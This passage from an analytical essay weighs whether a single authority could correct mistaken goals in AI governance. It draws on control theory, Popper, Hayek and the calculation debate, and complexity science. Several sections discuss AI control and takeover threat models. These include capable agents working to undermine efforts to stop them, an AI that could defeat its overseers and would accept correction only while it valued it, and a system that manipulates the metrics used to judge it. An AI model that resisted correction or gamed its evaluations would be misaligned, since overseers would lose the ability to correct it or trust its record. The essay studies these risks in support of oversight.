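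Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove a limit that no controller can avoid, using the example of someone balancing a stick on their palm. If the stick's tilt grows at rate p and the person reacts after a delay τ, an error in what the person sees can cause a movement of the stick at least e^(pτ) times as large, which is the factor by which an uncorrected tilt would grow during the delay. People take about 0.3 seconds to react, so this minimum amplification is 2.6 for a light stick 1.5 metres long and 6.5 for one a quarter as long, which is why short sticks are harder to balance.

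By the same formula, the minimum amplification is almost six times as large if the person watches a point a third of the way up the stick, because a low point can look still while the stick is moving. For a regulator, a badly chosen measure and a long delay make each other worse.

A more elaborate controller, which uses both the pendulum's angle and its rate of change, can tolerate a delay of up to √(2l/g), where l is the pendulum's length and g is gravity, according to *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021). The limit is 0.45 seconds for a length of one metre and 0.23 seconds for a quarter of a metre, so someone who reacts in 0.3 seconds could balance the longer pendulum but not the shorter one. *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) shows that, for simple unstable systems that first move the wrong way when pushed, the best linear controller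 has twice the safety margin of plain proportional control.

Under the data-rate theorem, a regulator needs more than one bit of information per doubling time to keep a doubling error within bounds. Suppose the regulator knows only that the error lies within a certain range. Over one doubling time the range becomes twice as wide, and one reliable yes-or-no answer halves it again. The requirements for independent errors add up, so 10,000 errors that each double every four months would require about 2,500 bits a month, which is very little data for a computer. But the information has to be accurate and concern those errors, and a regulator could collect terabytes of logs without getting it.

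Nobody has measured a, k or τ for a mistaken goal in the government of AI, and a goal error in society is not a single number that doubles on schedule. The figure of 5.8 months therefore illustrates how growth and delay interact, and is not a prediction. The model also assumes that the error does not resist correction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage does not resist the people clearing it up, with capable agents that would work to undermine any effort to stop them. With such agents, k would fall as x rose, so a correction that would have worked early on would fail later.

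### Removing rulers and reversing decisions

The philosopher Karl Popper made correction the central problem of politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He asked how institutions could stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and thought this question should replace the traditional one of who should rule. For him, the point of democracy was that people could dismiss their government without bloodshed. On this view, elections are an outer loop in which voters don't have to know the right goal or how to reach it, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and can remove whoever is in charge.

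Popper also explained why a well-meaning dictator would be slow to find mistakes. Authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so the dictator will not easily hear complaints and cannot tell whether a policy is having the effect he intended. Popper preferred small reforms because nobody can work out which part of a sweeping change caused which result. A single actor could avoid some of these problems by protecting its critics and testing policies in one region at a time, but it would have to keep choosing to do so even when the critics became inconvenient.

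The opposing case is that a single actor can change policy quickly. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that a policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree and as their preferences move further apart. This protects bad policies as well as good ones. If fifty states adopted a safety test by treaty and the test turned out to reward coaching, all fifty might have to ratify a replacement. A single authority could withdraw the test everywhere the day it learned of the problem.

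A single actor decides and acts faster than a group, but may take longer to detect an error. Suppose an error doubles every four months, so that the limit on total delay is 5.8 months. An authority that can decide and act in two weeks is too slow if its officials hide the bad news for six months. A group of governments that hears the news in one month and takes four months to agree and act is within the limit. If officials instead tell the authority within a month and the governments take six months to find out, only the authority corrects the error in time. These numbers are invented, but they show that the speed of deciding and acting does not alone determine whether a correction comes in time. Late reversals in centrally directed states, including during famines, are evidence about how long detection takes in practice.

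Fast reversal also helps only once the actor accepts that it was wrong. Tsebelis's vetoes slow down a government that wants to change course, so a single actor has the advantage when it is willing to correct its mistake. Popper was concerned with a government that does not want to change course, and this is where a single actor is most dangerous. Nobody can know in advance whether the actor will be willing to correct the mistakes it makes.

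Some errors become harder to reverse as time passes. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge concluded that decision-makers who cannot foresee the harm should prefer options whose errors they can detect quickly and correct cheaply.

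A single actor might escape half of this dilemma, because it could order an entrenched industry to change without winning over the firms that profit from it. However, it would have put its own budget and reputation into its first choice, and if it had imposed that choice everywhere, it would have no working alternative to switch to. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends doing some of the work in advance, by designing institutions and improving people's understanding of the challenges, so that decisions take less time when they are due. Such preparation helps less with detecting harms, because nobody in 1905 could have set up an agency to watch for a harm that nobody had imagined.

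### Overseers who are slower than what they oversee

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligent system. By meaningful control he means the ability to understand the system, change its goals (the outer loop), limit what it does, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence.

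Aguirre illustrates the argument with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how several working weeks pass at the company each time the chief executive sleeps. At that ratio, eight hours of sleep equal 400 hours of company time, or ten working weeks. The staff mean well, but they can't stop work to wait for an answer, so they work around the executive and gradually take over the decisions. Because this can happen without any disloyalty, Aguirre thinks the problem would remain even if AI systems shared our values perfectly.

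If errors grew at the company's pace, an error that doubles every four months in a human organisation would double every two and a half days. In the delay model, the longest tolerable delay would then fall from 5.8 months to three and a half days. Few courts or legislatures can detect a problem, decide what to do and act in that time.

But errors may not grow as fast as a system thinks. Building a factory or running a medical trial takes time however fast the planner is. An overseer can also make the system wait, for example by requiring a signature before it may spend money or copy itself. The chief executive loses control because the staff stop waiting, so this safeguard depends on someone enforcing the wait. Aguirre expects competition to weaken such rules, because a firm that waits for its people will lose to one that doesn't. A single authority without rivals would face less of this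 pressure, so this part of his case counts against an AI race and, to some extent, in favour of a single governor.

Aguirre's formal argument is weaker than his analogy. In his earlier essay, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025), the company runs at a hundred times the executive's speed. The essay relies on the popular form of Ashby's law and calls the impossibility of control close to a mathematical fact. Ashby's law does not support so general a claim, because a regulator with a coarse goal can manage with few responses. Aguirre concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. *Control Inversion* also accepts that a system might be controllable if developers built it with formal proofs of its behaviour and increased its capability only gradually, though Aguirre thinks they would have to reverse almost all their current priorities.

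The speed gap would also affect citizens who tried to correct a government that used fast AI to govern. If such a government made decisions at fifty times the present rate, it would make as many in a four-year term as governments now make in two centuries, so an election at the end of the term would register voters' judgment very late.

### Institutions that never forget their purpose

Human institutions rarely keep to one goal for long. Founders die, successors reinterpret what they said, and officials lose faith or take bribes. This drift undermines the plans of good founders, but it has also ended many bad regimes that nobody could vote out.

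Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could stop this drift. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals as data, keep copies in many places and compare them regularly. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of keeping the wrong value is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. If the goals were unclear in a new situation, the institution could restart an early copy of its AI and ask it what the goals implied.

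Finnveden and colleagues concluded that such an institution could competently pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Developers would first have to learn how to give an AI the goals they intend, and the institution would need enough power to defeat any outside threat. The researchers claimed only that this would be technically feasible, and left open whether anyone would do it.

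Their argument implies that reliability can be dangerous. Error correction of this kind compares the current goal with the original, so it cannot distinguish damage from improvement. If the founders had forgotten the interests of some group, the system would treat a later amendment to include them as a corrupted copy and restore the original. Bostrom noted that a singleton could also stop any internal challenge from forming. If AI preserved its goal as well, it would not undergo the slow decay that eventually weakened human dictatorships.

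Founders who worry that their goal is mistaken could leave it open and preserve only a procedure for changing it, such as a vote every ten years. They might get the procedure wrong too, for instance by giving the vote to the wrong people. That mistake is less serious if the voters can also amend the procedure, but every power to amend is also a way for someone to capture the institution. Founders who want protection against capture will therefore design different institutions from those who want room for correction, and a single actor has to choose one balance for everybody.

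### If the single actor is an AI

Elections, amendments and overrides all require people who can tell that the actor has gone wrong. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Rost argues that theories of government have always taken this ability for granted. They assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

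Rost tests what happens without it by imagining an AI far more capable than any human institution. The AI has a limited mandate, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People can suspend or replace it and must renew its authority from time to time. He also assumes that the AI tries to do its job, so any failure he finds would remain even if developers had given it roughly the right goals. He judges it by six standards: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, a limited remit and resilience.

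A central bank shows how accountability works when the gap is modest. The bank publishes its minutes. If they are obscure, legislators can question the governor, and if the answers are poor, politicians can appoint someone else as the next governor. With Rost's AI, all of these checks depend on whether the overseers can judge its work independently. If they cannot, the checks all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

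Correcting a mistaken goal is no easier. Rost's historical model is the Roman dictator, who received full powers in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned sixteen days after his appointment in 458 BC, once the military crisis was over. Rost points out that a dictator like him lived among people who could enforce these terms and ruin his reputation if he broke them. An AI that could defeat its overseers would accept correction only if it valued being correctable or faced barriers that even a far more capable mind could not get round. The first requires developers to have solved the alignment problem, and nobody has shown how to build the second. Rost adds a third possibility, that the AI might decide that keeping people's trust helped it to govern, but people could then correct it only for as long as it held that opinion.

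Rost finds deep failures on four of the six standards. He thinks better design could deal with two of them, the danger of relying on one system and the tendency of its mandate to grow. He thinks political theory has no answer yet to the other two, which are that citizens could not follow the system's reasons and could not effectively contest its power. Rost declares that he runs an organisation that studies this kind of governance.

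A critic could say that Rost built the result into the test, since a ruler whom nobody can understand is bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but it does not quite answer the objection, because he defines the AI as better than people at almost everything that matters to government. If an AI were better than people at some tasks and worse at others, its overseers would have some basis for judging it.

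People can also judge some results without following the reasoning behind them, as a patient can tell whether the pain has gone without understanding the drug. Rost considers a track record the most promising basis for an AI's authority, but he warns that a sufficiently capable system could foresee and influence the figures people use to judge it. The system might also be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measured what people cared about. Like the agency with the safety test, people would then see a score rise with no other measure to compare it with.

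He suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcome, and having several AI systems check one another, though his analysis covers only a single system. The checks would help only if the systems did not share blind spots. Keeping an AI confined might be hard, because if it did well in its first area, legislatures would have good reason to hand it another. Each transfer could be lawful and sensible by itself, while the officials who used to do the work moved on to other jobs. If the AI's goal later proved mistaken, people might still have the legal right to take the work back but no longer know how to do it.

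## Dispersed knowledge and whether AI can gather it

A single actor has to know what is going on before it can set good rules for AI or fix bad ones. Economists have argued for a century about how much one decision-maker can know about a society. The debate was first about factories and raw materials, and AI has reopened it.

### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Ludwig von Mises (1920) asked how a state that owned every factory would decide what to make and how to make it. He granted that its citizens could still trade consumer goods. The state would hand out coupons, and a teetotaller could swap his drink ration for something he liked better. If people regularly gave five cigarettes for one cigar, officials would learn how much people valued cigars. But the state would own all the machines and raw materials, so nobody would buy or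 sell them and they would have no prices.

Suppose a railway can go through a hill or round it. The tunnel takes more steel and labour, while the detour takes more land and track. An engineer in a market economy can add up the prices for each route and compare the totals. Without prices, he has no common unit for comparing tonnes of steel with hectares of land. Mises concluded that rational calculation would be impossible without prices. In a later text that Econlib reproduces, he allowed that a new socialist state could use old prices for a while, but he asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949.

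The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that the state could find the missing prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz explains the scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Households buy what they like, and a Central Planning Board sets a price for every input. Managers must accept those prices, choose the cheapest method, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board raises the price of steel if managers order more than the mills produce, and lowers it if steel piles up unsold. It needs no theory of how the economy works, as long as it can see shortages and surpluses. Lange suggested putting a statue of Mises in the board's great hall because Mises had forced socialists to face the problem.

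Friedrich Hayek first replied in 1940, with practical objections. Somebody would have to check the managers' calculations and work out whether methods they had rejected would have been cheaper. He also thought it was unclear what would motivate the managers or stop them from cheating.

His second reply, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), is more fundamental. Economists usually treat people's wants and the available resources as given, so that the best use of the resources follows by logic. Hayek objected that nobody has all these facts, a difficulty known as the knowledge problem. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty this month, and a factory manager knows of a machine standing idle. Such knowledge may be worthless by the time a report reaches the capital. Some of it is also lost when officials compile statistics. A national total for steel combines steel of different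 qualities in different places, and those differences may decide whether a particular job can go ahead.

Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's best-known example, a source of tin disappears and the price of tin rises. Users all over the world economise or turn to substitutes, and hardly any of them know why tin costs more.

Lange's board sets prices too, so the tin example doesn't refute him by itself. The important difference is who changes the price and how quickly. A merchant who hears in the morning that a mine has closed can raise the price of the particular grade of tin in his warehouse by noon. The board acts once a shortage shows up in its figures, and then changes one price for a whole category of goods.

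### Three versions of the knowledge problem

People who cite Hayek for or against AI planning often have different claims in mind. One is that an economy has so many goods, and so many ways of making them, that no planner could compute the best combination. Yuri Maltsev's foreword to Mises's essay recalls a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a fully detailed, balanced plan for one year would take 30,000 years to draw up, even with computers. Lange came to think that computers had solved this problem. *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, quotes him calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

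Hayek granted that planning an economy is a problem of pure logic for anyone who has all the facts, so faster computers do not answer his argument. His 1945 essay is mainly about the difficulty of getting the facts to the centre while they are still true and detailed enough to use. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later added that people often can't put what they know into words, which he called tacit knowledge. For example, a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how she does it.

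AI has weakened this transmission argument. Polanyi thought that learning the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, but the Cosmos Institute concedes that self-driving cars now work very well. The machines learned the skill from recordings, so nobody had to put it into words. A machine may therefore be able to copy knowledge that people cannot state.

The remaining claim is that some facts do not exist until people act, so there is nothing yet to transmit. For example, nobody knows what a new product will sell for until somebody offers it. Better sensors and bigger models help least with facts of this kind. Hayek developed the claim most fully after 1945, particularly in a 1968 lecture on competition as a discovery procedure.

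### A model of headquarters and local managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most developed case that AI-enabled centralized control might work. They consider "transformative AI", which could do all the cognitive work that people do, and ask who should own what once it exists. They list the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2023 essay, *Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?*, among earlier policy analyses in the spirit of their own.

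In the model, a firm such as a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. All three can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Each bears the whole burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it earns, so they all do too little. The best pattern of ownership is the one that most reduces this shortfall in effort.

The three share the earnings according to the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. It gives each of them the amount their arrival adds to the earnings, averaged over every order in which the three could join the business. The managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters. In half of the orders, a manager arrives before headquarters, so she adds only what she can earn alone. In a sixth of them she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in a third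 she arrives last.

Two numbers then decide the comparison. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy α is the share of her usual productivity that she keeps if she works without headquarters. Let v be what a little more effort adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Leaving out the case where all three are present, which is the same under either pattern of ownership, her reward for that effort is:

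λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés

v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns her own

When headquarters owns the cafés, a manager has nothing to run by herself, so the term with α disappears. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Centralised ownership is therefore sure to produce more if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α (Proposition 1). If a manager keeps half her productivity when working alone (α = 0.5), this condition requires joint direction to make her effort more than two and a half times as productive.

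Proposition 2 uses Hayek's idea of local knowledge. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, and she cannot pass this knowledge on. When headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café no longer helps, because the knowledge needed to run it is missing. The gain from λ therefore no longer affects the comparison, and the managers should own the cafés however large λ is.

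The model captures only part of Hayek's argument. His planner fails because it doesn't know which decision is right, whereas the model's headquarters does badly because its managers have less reason to learn about their neighbourhoods.

AI is relevant when it makes local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a shopkeeper who knows that one customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, and argue that Walmart's analysts can now find such patterns in sales data. If headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the café, Proposition 1 applies again.

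A headquarters that has access to all this knowledge may still be unable to digest it. Proposition 3 allows for N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés at a time. Centralised ownership is sure to do better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α = 0.5, the bracketed term is about 1.61. If headquarters can process five cafés, λ must exceed about 3.2. If AI lets it process all ten, λ need only exceed about 1.6, so coordination that doubles the value of a manager's effort would be enough.

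These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so centralised ownership might still do better when λ falls short of them, for instance if headquarters' investments matter much more than the managers'. Proposition 3 also considers only the cases where headquarters owns every café or none. A headquarters that can process only five cafés might instead buy those five and leave the rest to their managers.

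Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about ownership and the incentive to invest. They assume that joint direction makes effort more productive, without deriving this from anything headquarters knows. They also assume that all parties want to increase the same pool of earnings. The model leaves out the possibility that headquarters has a mistaken goal or that its decisions harm people outside the firm. It gives a reason to expect larger firms with less independent managers, but is much less informative about whether one authority could direct an economy.

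### Evidence from shops

Mrs. Fields Cookies is a vivid example of central control. In the 1980s its headquarters used an expert system, an early kind of AI that follows hand-written rules, to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to give away samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and headquarters staff came to decide which items each store would stock and how much of each.

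Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. The share held by single-shop businesses fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Other studies they cite find that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, and that big software investments predict later gains in market share.

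All of this fits the model, but most of it happened before modern AI, and retail concentration has other possible causes, such as mergers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small shop, which failed to make a profit.

Walmart is also a weak example of planning without markets. It buys from suppliers who can sell elsewhere, and its customers can go to another shop. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a firm works only because outside markets supply it with prices. If Walmart stocks the wrong goods, it soon finds out from its accounts. A planner who owned every shop and every supplier would have no such check, as Mises argued in 1920.

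Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that several forces could keep decisions local. AI that learns from past data can fail on rare cases, some of them dangerous, as in medical diagnosis. Signals take time to travel, so a trading system or a rover on Mars may have to act before the centre can reply. Contracts between AI systems would be incomplete because nobody can list every contingency in advance, so a local system may need the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Privacy law can prevent a firm from pooling data, and other laws may require a human judge or pilot. People may want a person in charge even when a machine would do as well.

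They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they add that local decisions may do better in periods of turbulence and innovation, when quick responses to local information are especially valuable. Anyone who governs advanced AI in the next few years will be working in such a period.

### Knowledge that only exchange creates

Davidson accepts that AI will ease some limits on human reasoning but denies that this makes planning workable. He distinguishes information, which people already have, from knowledge that arises only when someone acts in a particular situation. On his account, AI works out its answers in advance and outside the market, so it can gather information but can't have the knowledge that arises in exchange.

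In a direct reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the Cosmos Institute argues that no data about what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Sony Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company.

The example shows that someone had to try selling the product, but not that the decision had to be decentralised, since Morita imposed it from the top of a large company. An AI planner could also launch unusual products and see what happened. Davidson's objection is strongest against a system that only studies past data, whereas AI agents can now make offers, run experiments and learn from the results.

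Unlike a planner, Sony had rivals. If Morita had been wrong, Sony would have lost its own money, and other companies would have carried on with ideas he thought foolish. Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that abolishing the market removes these independent entrepreneurs, and that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate them. A planner could give a thousand AI agents their own budgets and tell them to compete. But if the agents could keep their profits and pursue ideas the planner disliked, the planner would have rebuilt a market. Otherwise, they would try only what the planner was willing to fund.

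How much a planner would lose by this is an empirical question that simulated contests between planners and markets can only partly resolve. These simulations usually fix in advance what people want and what firms can make, which leaves less to discover.

### A company's use of Hayek

Some AI developers have also made this argument. Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published *The Future Worth Building Is Human* in July 2026. The paper argues against training AI in a few places for everyone. It holds that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence", but because useful knowledge is tacit, local and short-lived, and belongs to the people who acquired it through their work. A central AI that tried to collect this knowledge would face the same difficulty.

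Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and the rules are fully known. It contrasts these with a restaurant, where the chef pursues several goals at once and keeps revising them. The company concludes that organisations should train and own models that fit their particular work.

It also sells the means of doing so. Five days later it released Inkling, which *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) describes as an open-weight model built for firms to fine-tune. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

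In the company's main test case, according to Inc. Russia, its staff worked with staff of the investment firm Bridgewater to train an existing open model on Bridgewater's internal data and expertise. The model scored 84.7 per cent on tests of financial reasoning, better than the closed models in the comparison, and cost about one-fourteenth as much to run. The two companies ran and graded the tests themselves, and nobody has checked the result independently.

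If the result holds up, it supports local models but weakens the claim that local knowledge has to stay with the people who acquired it. Some of what Bridgewater's analysts knew is now in a file, and whoever controls the file can copy it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict this change. So their disagreement with Thinking Machines is partly about who should own such files.

The centre may also obtain local knowledge without asking for it. Inc. Russia reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said businesses pay for closed AI models twice, first with money and then with the knowledge they reveal through their questions and corrections. Hayek's shipper, who had no reason to tell a planning board about his half-empty steamers, might now describe them to a chatbot to get help filling them.

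### What a regulator of AI would need to know

Some of Hayek's admirers apply the knowledge problem far beyond socialism. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) extends it to even a handful of tariffs and subsidies meant to improve the national economy. Hayward, in *Hayek's Central Thesis at 80*, writes that it "applies equally to many aspects of regulation". If they are right, an AI regulator would face nearly the same problem as a Soviet planner.

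"Equally" is too strong, because the knowledge a rule requires depends on what the rule is for. A planner who allocates computer chips has to compare what the chips are worth to a hospital, a film studio and a laboratory, and revise the comparison whenever circumstances change. A regulator who bans systems above an agreed capability level unless their safeguards have been tested has to know who is training large models, what the models can do and whether the safeguards work. Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. The result of a capability test is closer to scientific knowledge than to local knowledge, such as which steamer is half empty.

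Choosing the limit is harder than enforcing it. A strict limit prevents some harm but also some useful work, and the people who would have done that work know best what it was worth. A regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by capping the total computing power used for training and letting laboratories trade permits. The permits would tend to go to whoever would pay most, and the regulator would not have to know why. But it would still have to choose the cap, and the price of a permit would not reflect dangers to people outside the trade.

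Hayek also argued against planning on the grounds that prices already did what the planner proposed to do. No comparable system gathers knowledge about danger. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a developer who knows that a piece of software keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The managers may know who those users are and why they might be vulnerable. An ethical judgment needs both pieces of knowledge, but no price combines them the way the price of tin combines the effects of a closed mine and a new use for tin.

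Gogoll identifies two further obstacles inside software firms. The developer may regard the 72 hours as a technical compromise without seeing it as a privacy question. If he does raise it, his colleagues may discount his concern because ethics is outside his job. A central AI that read every firm's code and messages might gather the scattered facts, but it would also have to recognise which ones mattered, and officials would have to believe it. Gogoll's argument is conceptual, so it does not show how often these failures occur, but it suggests that collecting more data would solve only part of the problem.

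The lack of a price weakens the case for leaving AI safety to the market as well as the case for a central regulator. Hayek's argument shows that a central regulator will miss a great deal, but individual firms may not find what it misses unless something like liability or insurance gives them a reason to look.

Lange's method would also be harder to use for AI than for steel. His board could correct a wrong price later, because a shortage is visible and usually does limited harm. If a regulator loosened its safety rules until accidents began, some accidents might be too serious to be an acceptable way to learn. A year without accidents would not show whether the rules were working or the regulator had been lucky.

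### When everyone has AI

AI lets a central authority read and compare more, but it also lets everyone else do more that the authority would need to know about. Proposition 3 describes a firm, but it helps show how these two effects interact. Suppose AI doubles the number of cafés headquarters can process, from five to ten, while cheap AI tools double the total number of cafés, from ten to twenty. With α still at 0.5, the threshold that λ must exceed falls only from 3.2 to about 3.1.

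The tools might also make managers more independent. If a manager with an AI accountant and an AI buyer keeps 80 per cent of her productivity without headquarters, α rises to 0.8 and λ must exceed about 3.8. Centralised ownership would then be harder to justify than before anyone had AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge part of this, noting that machines may themselves multiply the contingencies a decision-maker has to consider. They still expect AI to favour centralisation on balance, but nobody has measured whether the centre's capacity is growing faster than the activity it would have to follow.

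How much dispersed knowledge an authority could gather through AI depends heavily on where the AI runs. If most people use a few closed models on servers run by the companies that own them, those companies can record what people ask and what the models do. An authority with access to the records would learn more about society as people used AI more. Open models have the opposite effect. Inc. Russia notes that developers who modify Inkling are responsible for assessing the risks of their own versions. If thousands of firms modified the model on their own machines, knowledge about those risks would be dispersed in the way Hayek described, and no authority would have a complete list of the versions.

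A single actor could therefore make its job easier by banning open models and sending all use through a few registered providers. Firms would lose the freedom to adapt AI to work that only they understand, and Thinking Machines considers such adaptation the main source of AI's value. The providers would also gain political power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect large AI companies to have more money for lobbying and more influence over what the public reads. The single actor would know more about how people used AI, but it would depend on the companies it was supposed to govern for that knowledge.

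## Prediction, cascades and control in complex systems

Even with a complete record of how people use AI, an authority would still have to predict what they will do next and how its own rules will change that. Some writers think this is impossible in any complex system. Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, argues in *How Power Works* that no top-down authority can precisely understand or fix such a system, because it never stops changing. Ross thinks AI has the features of a complex system and concludes that neither government regulation nor self-restraint by companies will work. The systems theorist Donella Meadows wrote more generally, in her essay *Dancing With Systems*, that self-organising systems full of feedback "are not controllable" and "are understandable only in the most general way".

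This claim is a weaker objection to central authority than it sounds, because Ross also denies that distributed institutions can control a complex system. If he is right, a treaty among many states would fail too. Meadows thought people could design and redesign systems they cannot control, and one of her success stories began with a national government. A 1986 federal law required American companies to report the chemicals each plant released. When the first figures came out in 1988, local newspapers listed the worst polluters. No fines or compulsory cuts followed, but reported emissions fell by 40 per cent within two years.

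Meadows also described a failure of central control at Dartmouth College, which removed the thermostats from individual offices and put a central computer in charge. Anyone who was too hot had to phone an office across campus. Its staff took hours or days to respond and often overcorrected, so room temperatures swung more widely than before. The emissions law, by contrast, gave people new information and left each company to decide what to do about it.

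### How far ahead anyone can forecast

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error about the future. If the error doubles every T months, the number of months for which a forecast remains good enough is:

T × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose errors double every month and a regulator can tolerate an error of 10 per cent. Measurements accurate to 1 per cent give it 3.3 months of useful forecasts. Measurements a thousand times as precise give it 13.3 months, because errors take about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another thousandfold gain in precision would add only about ten months. If the regulator could instead slow the system so that errors doubled every two months, its forecasts would stay useful for twice as long without better measurements.

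An AI forecaster would face the same limit, however much data it collected. But nobody has shown that AI and the society around it are chaotic in this technical sense.

Totals are also often predictable when details are not. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn down, but if each of 10,000 houses has a 1 per cent chance of a fire this year, it can expect about 100 fires and will rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. This works only if the fires are independent. If all the houses have the same faulty boiler, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the fault sets them all alight together, the average is still 100, but each year there will be either no fires or 10,000. Products built on the same AI model are more like the houses with the same boiler, because a flaw in the model could affect them all at once.

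*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a similar gap between totals and details in AI training. A model's training loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, parameters and computing power. It is much harder to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. Perplexity, which OpenAI wants to use as part of its test for capability thresholds, is e raised to the power of this loss. A regulator might therefore forecast quite well when a developer will cross a perplexity threshold and still not know what the new model will be able to do.

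Experts have badly misjudged specific AI abilities. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to "resist AIs for several years at least". In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent for earlier models. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that by September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared even its hardest tier saturated.

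LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues note in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that researchers disagree about whether AI abilities emerge suddenly. Some of the apparent jumps may come from how tests are scored. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. A regulator who tracked accuracy on single steps would have had some warning of the jump.

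### Whether more connections make a system unstable

A regulator needs forecasts less if disturbances die out by themselves. In the early 1970s, the prevailing view was that complexity helped keep ecosystems stable. The ecologist Robert May challenged this view in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), which *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls "something of a polemic". May built on computer studies by Gardner and Ashby, the same Ashby who formulated the law of requisite variety. They had connected 4, 7 or 10 variables at random and found that the systems suddenly became unstable once they had enough connections.

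May imagined S species, each of which returns to its usual numbers at a rate of 1 if left alone. Any species affects any other with probability C. The effects are random, as likely to help as to harm, and have a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. If S is large, small disturbances almost certainly die out when

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly grow when σ√(SC) is above 1. Each species receives about SC random pushes, which partly cancel out, so together they are about √(SC) times as strong as a single push. The system is stable as long as this combined push is weaker than each species' own tendency to recover.

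With σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, a system of 100 species has a value of 0.3 × √10 = 0.95 and is stable. With 200 species, the value is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34 and the system is unstable. The system is stable with up to 111 species.

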